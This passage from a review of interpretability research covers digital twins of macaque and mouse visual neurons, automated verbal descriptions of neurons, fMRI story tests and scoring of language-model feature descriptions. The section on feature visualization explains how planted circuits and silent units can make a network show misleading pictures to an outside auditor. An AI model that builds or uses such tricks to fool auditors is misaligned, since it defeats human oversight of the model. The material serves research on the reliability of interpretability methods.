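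People find patterns easily, so the group also measured similarity with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of how alike two images look. The ten lowest-ranked images resembled one another significantly more than they resembled random images in 281 of the 315 V1 neurons and in all 168 V4 neurons. The group uses the term "dual-feature selectivity" for this pattern, in which one kind of feature excites a neuron and another suppresses it. Lad and colleagues later built their verbal descriptions from the same two kinds of images.

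The two extremes explain only part of what such a neuron does. In the twin, an image's similarity to the neuron's best and worst images accounted for 23% of the variance in predicted responses for the average graded V4 neuron, compared with 4% when random images replaced the best and worst ones.

### How far the evidence for suppression reaches

The monkeys never saw the LEIs or the lowest-ranked images from the large set. Karantzas and colleagues instead used the 75 test photographs that the V1 monkeys had seen, and the 150 color and grayscale versions used for V4. For each neuron, they picked the image with the lowest predicted response and checked where it ranked among the recorded responses. In graded neurons it usually ranked near the bottom, with a response below the resting rate. In neurons with a skewness above 2, its rank was close to random, because nearly all their weak responses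 are equally weak. This tests the predictions against the animals' recorded responses, but the weakest of 75 photographs is much less extreme than the weakest of 1.28 million.

For the extreme images, the group relied on cross-model verification, which scores images on separately trained models. LEIs consistently ranked near the bottom of the comparison images, and MEIs near the top. But an image could lose almost half of its predicted response and still rank above nearly every photograph. Images in the V4 comparison by Pierzchlewicz and colleagues lost that much when a different kind of model scored them. For V1, the second model also had the same architecture as the first, so the two could share errors from the architecture as well as from the recordings.

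Ding and colleagues made a broader check of this kind on 97 neurons. They recomputed VEIs with a different starting image, a newly trained model, another measure of diversity, another optimization method and another architecture. Each time, the new images resembled the neuron's original VEIs far more than other neurons' VEIs. The VEIs are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one network. For VEIs, the group also had the animals' responses as evidence.

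Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, ran the missing experiment on suppression. They trained models of neurons in macaque V4 and used them to rank 500,000 natural images by each neuron's predicted response. In a later session, they showed the monkey the ten highest- and ten lowest-ranked images along with hundreds of random ones. The typical neuron's median response to its lowest-ranked images was weaker than about 94% of its responses to random images, and its median response to its highest-ranked images was stronger than 98% of them. The lowest-ranked images also evoked weaker responses than the blank gray screen that followed them. The comparison with the gray screen matters because an image can evoke the weakest response of any image at its contrast without suppressing the neuron. Part of the difference could be a rebound after the image disappeared, but the paper's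 example neuron also fired less than it had before the image appeared.

Karantzas and colleagues describe these recordings as multi-unit, so they may mix several neurons, as in the 2019 V4 study. Mixing makes responses look more graded. If four neurons with a skewness of 2 responded independently, their sum would have a skewness of 1, close to the median of 0.87 that Gondur and colleagues measured. The suppression is real, because a drop below the resting rate requires at least one neuron in the mixture to be suppressed. But the excitation and suppression could come from different neighboring neurons. Karantzas and colleagues isolated single neurons but did not show them the extreme images, and Gondur and colleagues showed photographs instead of synthesized LEIs. Showing LEIs to isolated neurons would test whether the same neuron can be both excited and suppressed.

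The journal *eLife* judged that the first version of the paper by Karantzas and colleagues offered "compelling evidence" and an important advance. One of the two reviewers was more critical, objecting in the published reviews that the twin failed to capture about half of the V4 neurons well, that nobody had validated its responses to the large image set, and that suppression by particular features was already known. The group revised the text without adding new analyses, and the reviewer accepted the revision.

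The most important limitation given in the final paper is that its conclusions "rely heavily on in silico analyses." The group defends the approach by pointing to earlier experiments that confirmed MEIs in animals. Those experiments support it only partly, because a twin can be accurate about strong responses and wrong about weak ones, as the group's own results for the less graded neurons show.

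### Choosing images that could expose a wrong account

Rival accounts of a neuron usually predict the same response to its MEI, so images that differ slightly from the MEI are better for telling the accounts apart. Random changes make an easy test, because they often add structure that hardly any neuron would prefer. A harder test changes only the features that are irrelevant under an account, or only those that are essential. For a bipartite neuron, researchers could shift only the texture by a few degrees in one image, and only the fixed pattern by the same distance in another. The account predicts a strong response only to the first image.

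Showing parts of the MEI tests whether the neuron needs all of it. When Ding and colleagues removed the variable subfield from the MEI, the response in the mice fell to 33%, and when they removed the fixed subfield it fell to 74%. The 74% may understate how much the fixed pattern matters, because the masks left some of the removed content visible. In the images built from textures, filling the fixed subfield with random photograph crops lowered the response to 55%. The two experiments started from different images, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the wrong pattern seems to have lowered the response more than a missing one did, which could mean that some patterns there suppress the neuron, an effect that exciting images alone would not show.

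Weak and suppressive images therefore belong in the test set too, along with a blank screen to measure the resting rate. Gondur and colleagues measured how much such images add by training new networks to imitate their V4 models. Networks trained on both the highest- and lowest-ranked images predicted responses to random photographs better than networks trained only on the highest-ranked. For a neuron that is nearly silent at rest, weak images are still useful if they contain the feature that supposedly excites it.

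If the twin that produced an account also chooses all the test images, its blind spots will carry over into the test. Researchers can reduce this problem by fitting a second twin of a different kind and picking the images on which the two disagree most:

x = argmax |r̂₁(x) − r̂₂(x)|, at fixed brightness and contrast

When two twins predict different responses to an image, at least one prediction must be wrong, and the neuron's response shows which is further off. Cross-model verification instead keeps images on which the models agree, which gives more confidence in an MEI but finds fewer errors.

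These tests all take recording time. Suppose that for each neuron, researchers show the MEI 20 times and show 20 near misses, 20 suppressive images and 20 partial ones once each. At the pace of the mouse experiments, testing 150 neurons this way would take three hours, and testing 60 would take about 70 minutes. Showing each image once is enough to measure the average response to a group of images, as Ding and colleagues confirmed for VEIs, but not to identify which one failed. To do that, researchers have to repeat the images that seem most likely to have failed in another session, provided they can find the same neurons again.

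## Testing a verbal description of a neuron

A person still has to interpret the computed images. One of the V4 neurons studied by Lad and colleagues responds most strongly to photographs that contain something like an eye. From those photographs, a person could conclude that the neuron detects eyes, dark discs, or any glossy round thing with a bright highlight. Showing the animal the same photographs again can't show which interpretation is right, because the neuron would respond strongly to them under all three.

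In a stricter test, a person or a language model describes in words what excites the neuron, a generative model makes new stimuli from that description alone, and researchers check how the neuron responds. The new stimuli can't reflect anything the describer noticed but left out, so a strong response is evidence for the description itself.

### From photographs to words and back

Lad and colleagues automated this test in May 2026 for 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. These were the neurons that the digital twins predicted well enough, 84% and 52% of those recorded. The procedure for each neuron was:

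1. Rank 1.2 million photographs by the twin's predicted response and keep the 15 highest. For neurons with graded responses, keep the 15 lowest as well.
2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles images and text, describe each photograph in enough detail for someone to recreate it.
3. Give Gemini only the 15 captions and ask for one paragraph on what they share: the feature that matters, what can vary, and the typical size, position and colors. The 15 lowest photographs get a separate paragraph.
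4. Have Gemini turn the paragraph into 15 prompts for new pictures.
5. Generate one picture per prompt with Imagen 4.0, a text-to-image model.
6. Rotate, shift and rescale each picture slightly, except that the rotation can be any angle. Run every version through the twin and keep the one with the most extreme predicted response.

The group worked from captions because current models compare many texts more reliably than many images. The V1 descriptions mostly named orientations, stripe widths and contrast, while the V4 descriptions combined shape, color and texture.

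A neuron passed if its best picture had a more extreme predicted response than nearly all of the 1.2 million photographs. As a baseline, the group put random photographs through the same rotations, shifts and rescaling:

| Area and type of description | Neurons | In the most extreme 5% | Random photographs | In the most extreme 1% | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
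| V4, suppressing | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The 5% threshold is lenient, since a picture can pass it even if 60,000 photographs have a stronger predicted response. Taking the best of 15 pictures makes the test more lenient. Among 15 photographs drawn at random, at least one falls in the top 5% for 54% of neurons, even without rotating or shifting the photographs. The reported baselines are far lower, so they can't be best-of-15 results. The gap between the columns therefore overstates what the descriptions contribute.

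The 1% threshold is more convincing. Fifteen random photographs would pass it for about 14% of neurons, and the search over rotations would raise that by an unknown amount, but the exciting descriptions passed it for more than 80%. The suppressing descriptions in V1 did much worse. They passed the 5% threshold hardly more often than 15 random photographs would, and the 1% threshold for just under half of the neurons. They seem to work well for some neurons and not at all for others. Lad and colleagues suggest that the images that suppress a V1 neuron may be too varied for one description, or that words and image generators are too imprecise about fine stripes.

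In the V1 test, the search tries every rotation angle, so a description with the wrong orientation would pass as easily as one with the right orientation. The group's positive control, the mention of oriented edges, is also weaker than it appears. Gemini's training data very likely included material on edge detectors, and the prompt described the images as activating "a single neuron in a vision model", although the group says that the system found the edges without prior knowledge of neuroscience.

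Every response in the table is the twin's prediction. No monkey saw the generated pictures, and Lad and colleagues call testing in the animal an essential next step. They trust the predictions because they kept only neurons whose responses the twin predicted well, and because the V4 experiment by Willeke and colleagues had confirmed images from a similar twin in a living monkey. However, that experiment tested MEIs and photographs, not pictures from a text-to-image model.

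### Do similar neurons get similar descriptions?

Descriptions could be accurate for each neuron and still miss how the neurons relate to one another. To check this, Lad and colleagues measured the similarity between each pair of neurons, using the twin's predicted population activity for each neuron's preferred photographs. They also measured similarity using numerical representations of the photographs, the captions and the descriptions, then correlated the results across all pairs.

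In V4, the similarities between neurons based on predicted activity correlated at 0.52 with those based on the photographs and at 0.36 with those based on the descriptions. In V1, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.23. All four correlations were far higher than those for shuffled neurons. Some of the agreement may be automatic, because two neurons that share preferred photographs will be similar in every representation.

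Comparing with the newly generated pictures avoids much of that problem. The predicted activity for these pictures preserved the original similarities with a correlation of 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. The V4 descriptions therefore distinguish between neurons, at least in the twin, but the V1 descriptions lose most of the detail.

### Stories written for a patch of cortex

Generative causal testing uses the same kind of loop with language, and its last step is a test in a living brain. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, scanned three people with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The smallest unit it measures is a voxel, here a cube 2.6 mm wide that can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons.

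Each person had listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories. For every voxel, the group fitted an encoding model, which predicts the voxel's response from a language model's internal activity on the same text. They ran phrases of one to three words through the encoding model, and GPT-4 summarized the phrases with the highest predicted responses into five candidate explanations, such as "food preparation". GPT-4 then wrote new phrases for each candidate, and the group kept the candidate whose phrases had the highest predicted response.

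The researchers tested 17 voxels per person, chosen by hand for variety from the 40 on which two encoding models, built from different language models, agreed most closely. GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's explanation, and the participants read them on a screen in the scanner. For one participant, the researchers also played five of the stories as synthetic speech, which worked slightly less well.

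Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraphs than to the others, compared with about 26 expected by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. The prompts for the stories included both the explanations and some of the phrases that had scored highest in the encoding model. To estimate how much the phrases contributed, the group looked at other voxels with the same explanation, for which those phrases had not been chosen. The increase in these voxels was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 in the target voxels, so most of the effect came from the explanation.

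The clearest failures came from the participant who read the most stories. Three of that person's 17 voxels responded less to their own paragraphs than to the rest: "surprise" (−0.14), "emotion" (−0.11) and "hair and clothing" (−0.10). "Death" had almost no effect (0.06), while "measurements" (0.79) and "food preparation" (0.60) worked best. The paragraphs for the failed explanations were on topic, and the encoding models had predicted increases for all three, including 1.38 for "surprise". Antonello and colleagues therefore attribute most failures to the encoding models. The models also predicted an average effect of 1.49 across the 17 voxels, far above the measured average of 0.26.

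The group also wrote stories for whole regions. All eight regions they tested in this participant responded significantly to the paragraphs written for them, and some explanations matched established preferences, such as "body parts" for an area known to respond to bodies. But the explanation for the occipital face area was "personal growth and reflection". Text on that theme raised the region's response, but hardly anyone would say the explanation describes what the region does.

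Three regions that respond to places were harder to tell apart, because the paragraphs for any one of them excited all three. The group then searched for explanations that would excite only one of the three. "Location names" worked for one region and "unappetizing foods" for another, but "spatial positioning and directions" still excited all three. In a second participant, the method separated all three regions. An explanation like "unappetizing foods" describes how a region differs from the other two, and may not describe what excites it most.

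The success rate was lower when the group searched for unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. In one person, 47 of 73 small candidate regions responded significantly as predicted, but in another only 21 of 128 did. These candidates had passed a threshold for agreement between encoding models, so even stable explanations often fail when researchers don't handpick the targets.

### Scoring descriptions of language-model units

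AI researchers usually test a description the other way around, by measuring how well it predicts a unit's activation on existing text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023. GPT-4 read five excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL and wrote a description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Of 307,200 neurons, only about 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher.

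Most later work describes features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers have also added scores that take less compute than the original one, called simulation. In detection, a language model reads the description and judges which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description.

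By 2026, several studies had shown that these scores are hard to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared language models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, features from both received similar fuzzing scores. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. A description can therefore be accurate and score highly without revealing anything the network learned.

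The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features using different texts, samples, wordings and models to write the descriptions. For simulation scores on one small model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable score, and fuzzing was unreliable under every change.

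Fuzzing has a more basic flaw in at least one widely used dataset. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored scores for GPT-2 features and found that excerpts that didn't activate a feature had an average of 3.6 marked words, compared with 1.9 in excerpts that did. A rule that only counted the marks, given the number used for inactive excerpts, was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over active and inactive excerpts), while the language models that had read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. Chen did not find that this changes which features rank highest, and the descriptions do carry information. On text without these cues, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it used the right description and at 0.013 when it used another feature's.

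Researchers have started to make the tests harder. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models score each other's descriptions, and some of the excerpts that don't activate the feature do activate a similar one. If a description fits both features, the scorer can't use it to tell those excerpts from the ones that activate the right feature. Some descriptions now come from models trained to write them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explain their own features better than other models do, but one of its two scores measures agreement with existing descriptions, so a model could raise that score by copying their mistakes.

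The activations in all of these tests are exact, unlike the twin's predictions for the macaque neurons, so only the examples and the scoring model introduce uncertainty.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A small example from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, shows how the choice of test determines which wrong descriptions pass. A unit responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the unit. Overlap is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do either:

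| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking a description only against the most activating examples measures recall, so a description that is too broad, such as "animal", can get a perfect score. Vaguer descriptions are even less likely to fail this check, and the filter used in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model treat words like "things" and "terms" as possible signs of vagueness. Oikarinen and colleagues found that only five of 18 measures reliably penalized both descriptions that were too broad and those that were too narrow. The correlation score from 2023 failed to penalize the broad ones because half of its test examples were strongly activating.

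Testing a description with new stimuli made from it measures something close to precision, so it favors narrow descriptions. Pictures of dogs would excite the pet unit every time, even though "dogs" is too narrow a description of it. Antonello and colleagues suspect that "birthdays" is too narrow for one of their voxels, which may respond to social gatherings in general. They also tested two explanations each for some voxels, and usually only one worked.

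The macaque test can accept descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, because it scores each neuron only on its best picture. Suppose a neuron responds to pets and its description is "animal". If one in five generated animals is a pet, a set of 15 pictures will include at least one pet 96% of the time. Lad and colleagues reduce this risk by asking for specific sizes, colors and positions. Reporting how many of the 15 pictures excite the neuron would expose descriptions that are too broad. Checking whether the description also fits other photographs with high predicted responses would expose those that are too narrow.

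### Unrequested features and shared biases

An image generator always adds details that the prompt doesn't mention. A prompt for a glossy sphere also produces a background, a light source and shadows, and a neuron might respond to those. Generated pictures can also evoke stronger responses than photographs. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) used pictures generated from text to test descriptions of units in image classifiers, a method still used in *LINE* (2026). When *CoSy* compared generated pictures of an object with photographs of it, the classifier's unit for that object typically responded slightly more to the generated ones.

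Lad and colleagues used random photographs as their baseline, so their result includes any general advantage of generated pictures. Pictures generated from other neurons' descriptions would be a better control, because the same generator would add the same kinds of extras. Antonello and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared each paragraph with paragraphs that the same model wrote for other voxels. The population-level result in V4 is somewhat reassuring, because a general preference for generated pictures would not preserve the similarities between particular neurons.

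The describing model may also share the twin's biases. The V4 twin takes its features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, the ranked photographs come from ImageNet, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with ImageNet. If the twin wrongly predicts that a neuron prefers dog faces, Gemini will describe dog faces well, Imagen will draw them well, and the twin will respond strongly to the images. Lad and colleagues argue that random ImageNet photographs share these biases and still score poorly. This comparison shows that the descriptions carry information about the twin's preferences, but it doesn't show that the neuron shares those preferences.

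The encoding model predicted that the "surprise" voxel would respond strongly to text about surprise, but the measured response fell, even though GPT-4 wrote suitable paragraphs and two encoding models had agreed well enough for the voxel to be selected. Still, voxels with more agreement between the models tended to respond more strongly to their paragraphs.

Testing the macaque descriptions in the animal would require showing it both the generated pictures and the photographs that the twin ranked highest, in the same session. If the neuron responded to the photographs but not to the pictures, the fault would lie in the description or the generator. If it responded to neither, the twin would be wrong about the neuron, and the description would be accurate for the twin but not for the neuron.

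## How feature visualization fares in artificial networks

An image that researchers synthesize for a unit of an artificial network is certain to excite that unit, but it may not explain how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behavior on relevant test data, and they show two ways to do this.

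### A circuit that swaps the picture

The group started with Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier in which each unit of the last layer stands for one category. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The group built a new unit, A, that responds to photographs just as F does but has a donut as its visualization. The circuit has six units, including D and F:

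E = 1 for a photograph, 0 for an image from feature visualization

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. For example, k could be 100, and a photograph of a feather could give F = 20 and D = 1. E is 1 for the photograph, so B is 0, C is 20, and A copies F. During feature visualization E is 0, so C is 0, B equals D, and A copies D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a donut, although A does not respond to donuts in photographs.

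All of this depends on E, the output of a small classifier that the group trained to distinguish 1.28 million photographs from 472,500 images taken from various stages of feature visualization. The classifier was right on 99.49% of new images. Its task is easy because feature visualization starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph at any stage.

The group could shuffle all the visualizations by attaching the circuit to every unit in the last layer. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. Shuffling lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.146% to 68.744%. On photographs of objects outside the ImageNet categories, the altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.62% of images.

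### Silent units

The other method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that feature visualization usually drives units much harder than any photograph does. The group added an extra term to each of the 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier:

new output = y + max(0, w′ · x + b)

Here y is the unit's original output and x is the input to the layer. The new filter w′ combines the unit's original filter with a strong pattern orthogonal to it, and b is negative enough to keep the extra term at zero for all the photographs. The group calls the source of this term a silent unit. As gradient ascent raises y, it also raises w′ · x, because w′ contains the original filter. Once w′ · x is large enough to make the extra term nonzero, the added pattern dominates the optimization.

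With the same pattern in every silent unit, all 512 visualizations became nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change. Starting the optimization from a photograph instead of noise didn't help.

Some researchers have proposed auditing AI models with feature visualization. A company with something to hide could in principle use either trick to deceive an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be realistic. An auditor who knew about a particular trick could probably detect it, and one who also visualized units D and F would find their pictures unchanged. But an auditor who relied only on the picture of unit A would be wrong about that unit, even though its activation is high.

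### The sanity check

Most networks contain no planted circuits, so it matters more whether an ordinary network also processes visualizations differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1. They used units in the last layer because we already know what those units respond to. The "cat" unit, for example, responds to cats. If a visualization of this unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

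For each layer, the group computed the Spearman correlation (the correlation between ranks) of the activations that two images produce. They did this for two photographs of the same category, for two photographs of different categories, and for a photograph and a visualization of the same category. They then put the last result on a scale set by the other two:

s = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

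The score measures how closely a visualization's activations resemble those of, say, a cat photograph. It is 1 if the resemblance is as close as another cat photograph's, and 0 if it is no closer than an airplane photograph's. The group computed ten visualizations for each of ten random categories and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The visualizations therefore activated the right output unit, but in those first two thirds their activity differed from that of matching photographs about as much as the activity of unrelated photographs did.

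A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might fail in this way. The group recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs, one showing only objects outside the ImageNet categories. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same object from that set still produced much more similar activations than a visualization and a matching ImageNet photograph did. A change of subject matter alone therefore does not explain the result, though visualizations may differ from ImageNet photographs much more than these other photographs do.

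The low scores in the earliest layers are the least worrying. Units there respond to edges and textures, which two cat photographs need not share, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization may differ in such details. They put more weight on the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. But the comparison matches activations position by position, so even in these layers an image covered in cat eyes could score low although the network detects each eye in the usual way. Photographs also show cats in different positions, which lowers the same-category baseline, but they rarely repeat one feature across the whole image.

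Even if a visualization passes the check, it can give the wrong idea of what excites the unit. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a unit may respond to the grass alone, yet a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass. The published result also covers only one network and one visualization method, the one Olah and colleagues introduced in 2017.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

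A better optimizer would not remove the problem completely, because the highest and lowest points of a function say little about its other values. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for a person who knows the following about a unit f:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are an image with the lowest activation, an image with the highest, and the two activations. Each pixel lies between 0 and 1. The person uses Φ(f) to make a guess, g(x), about the unit's activation for every possible image. Guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max every time is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule for guessing can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any unit f, there is another unit f′ of the same general type with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

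max over x of |f′(x) − g(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The result holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks (including trained ones), piecewise linear functions, and functions that only rise or only fall as pixels get brighter. For convex functions, the guaranteed error is at least a quarter of the range. A companion theorem shows that for all these types, including convex functions, the two images don't guarantee a correct answer even on the easier task of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The images do determine a function completely if it is constant, or linear with a single input.

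An example with two pixels shows why. Let f₁(x) = x₂ and f₂(x) = 1 − x₁, where each pixel value is between 0 and 1. Both functions reach their minimum of 0 at the image (1, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (0, 1), so feature visualization could give a person the same two pictures for both. But for the image (1, 1), f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0.

The earlier result that the MEI of an LN neuron is its filter depends on a different limit on the image. If the norm of the image is fixed and the individual pixels are unrestricted, f₁ is largest at (0, 1) and f₂ at (−1, 0), so the pictures show the two filters. But this only helps someone who already knows that the function is linear, and neither cortical neurons nor most units in deep networks are linear.

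The theorem describes the worst case, and the group leaves open how often training produces units whose pictures mislead. They argue that the counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. They also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret. Among 84 units, people did better on those whose direction of gradient ascent changed less over the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and people's scores). The relationship was weaker when measured over the whole optimization, and another measure of linearity showed no relationship, so this is weak evidence.

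### Can people use the pictures?

Several experiments have measured how much visualizations help people predict a unit's behavior. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people reference images for a channel of Inception-V1. The references were either synthesized images or the photographs that activated the channel most and least. Participants then had to choose which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel.

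Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized reference images and 92% with photographs, while people without references were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only one reference image, they scored 65% with a synthesized image and 73% with a photograph. People who knew the technique did no better than people who didn't, and picking channels with especially clear visualizations made no significant difference.

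The task somewhat favored photographs, because the images people had to judge were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs to judge because a useful explanation has to cover natural inputs. The task was also easy, since one of the two photographs came from the very top of the channel's range and the other from the very bottom. Above-chance scores are compatible with the theorem, which doesn't rule out good guesses for particular units but provides no way to know in advance which units those are.

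Olah and colleagues had argued that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what only occurs alongside the cause. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces in photographs, for example, but an optimized image could contain only the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different place in each with a grayish patch of average color. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

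Participants were right 68% of the time with synthesized references and 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference. Without references they were still right 60% of the time, probably because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. The visualizations therefore added about eight percentage points, and there was no evidence that they helped participants understand causes better than photographs did.

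Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, which ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some of the networks had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than Inception-V1. Photographs were more helpful than synthesized images for every network, including one trained to resist adversarial images, whose visualizations were clearer than those of the ordinary version.

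In two of the networks, the group also made the task slightly harder by drawing the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy then fell close to chance with synthesized references and also dropped sharply with reference photographs, so people had learned less about the units than their scores on the easy task suggested.

### What has changed since

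These experiments tested 2017-style visualizations, and researchers have since changed both the methods and how they evaluate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends measuring how much an explanation raises the probability that a person predicts the model correctly. Visualizations raised it by about 32 percentage points in the first experiment and eight in the one with patches, so their usefulness depends heavily on the task. Zimmermann and his co-authors estimated that testing all 7,000 or so units of Inception-V1 with people would cost about $25,000, and they released their data to help others develop automated measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes such measures, including one for how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and compares them with people's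 judgments.

One of the newer methods starts from a photograph instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes how to exaggerate whatever in a given photograph excites a unit, by maximizing

f(x) − λ ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the photograph, h is the activity of a chosen hidden layer, and λ sets how closely the new image must match the photograph in that layer. The resulting images passed the sanity check. On average, their activations resembled those of photographs from the same category even more than the photographs' activations resembled one another's.

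The second term directly rewards hidden activity like that of a photograph, which explains part of this success. An image can also score above 1 because it is typical of its category, even if it is no more natural than a photograph. If each photograph's activations were the sum of a part common to its category and an equally large part of its own, two photographs from the same category would have a correlation of 0.5, but an image that produced only the common part would have a correlation of 0.71 with each of them.

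In the paper's small test, people predicted responses to images that excited a unit in an unusual way. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the most activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The standard errors were about five percentage points, so the advantage of accentuated images over photographs is not convincing.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations in each channel of several hidden layers have nearly the same distribution as they do for a set of reference photographs, rather than maximizing activation. For a unit inside the network, it can also give more weight to the activations relevant to that unit, so that the image for a beak detector doesn't include the grass behind a bird.

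They also found that ResNet-50 assigned standard visualizations of its own categories to the correct category only 21% of the time, compared with 99.9% for VITAL's images. This can happen because raising the score for "candle" doesn't stop another category's score from rising even higher. CLIP, a different network, recognized the intended category in 7% of the standard images, 67% of VITAL's, and 69% of photographs. When asked to describe the images in their own words, the 58 participants in a study were also more accurate with VITAL's than with the standard ones.

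Görgün and colleagues used photographs to produce these images, so the images again resemble photographs partly by design. This matters most for units inside the network, where people compare the synthesized image with the image patches that excite the unit most. If they find the two similar, that confirms that the matching worked, but not that they learned anything from the synthesized image that they couldn't learn from the patches.

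Photographs also have limits. Someone with access to a network can manipulate which photographs activate a unit most, and the theorem applies to the highest-ranked photographs much as it does to synthesized images. Zhou and colleagues point out that when researchers take all photographs above an activation threshold, many barely exceed it, and that moving the threshold slightly can change many of the examples.

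Despite their criticism, Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualization useful for exploration, meaning finding hypotheses to test by other means. They advise always combining it with photographs and further methods. Olah and colleagues had already given similar advice in 2017, writing that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Researchers still apply the technique to new kinds of network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies it to image generators and finds that the early layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce pictures like those from older image classifiers.

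### Could the same failures occur in cortex?

A digital twin of a mouse's cortex could contain something like a fooling circuit by accident, although nobody can wire the cortex itself to deceive an experimenter. If part of the twin is inactive for all the training photographs but active for synthesized images, its errors hardly affect the training score, and gradient ascent may exploit them.

Silent units could plausibly cause this. If a twin's units output zero below a threshold, one of them might stay below it for every training photograph. Its gradient would then always be zero, so training on the neural data would never change its weights. An optimized image could push the unit over the threshold and raise the predicted response without any basis in the data. Averaging over several twins with different starting weights, as Walker and Sinz did, should reduce the effect, because different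 units would be silent in each.

An inception loop can expose such errors. In an artificial network with a fooling circuit, the donut image really excites unit A, so measuring the unit's activation doesn't reveal the problem. But if the circuit exists only in the twin, the real neuron will probably respond weakly to the donut, contrary to the twin's prediction.

The theorem applies to real neurons as well as to artificial units. A person who knows only a neuron's MEI and LEI can't reliably predict its response to other images, even if the animal's responses to both images match the predictions exactly. This limit doesn't apply to the twin, which gives a separate prediction for every image. A neuroscientist could repeat Borowski's experiment with a real neuron by showing people its MEI and asking which of two photographs had evoked the stronger recorded response.

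The problem behind the sanity check is the hardest to rule out. A neuron in V4 or the inferotemporal cortex might respond strongly to its MEI because the image activates an unusual combination of neurons in earlier areas. The measured response would then match the twin's prediction, but the image would misrepresent how the neuron responds in everyday vision.

### Running the sanity check on recorded neurons

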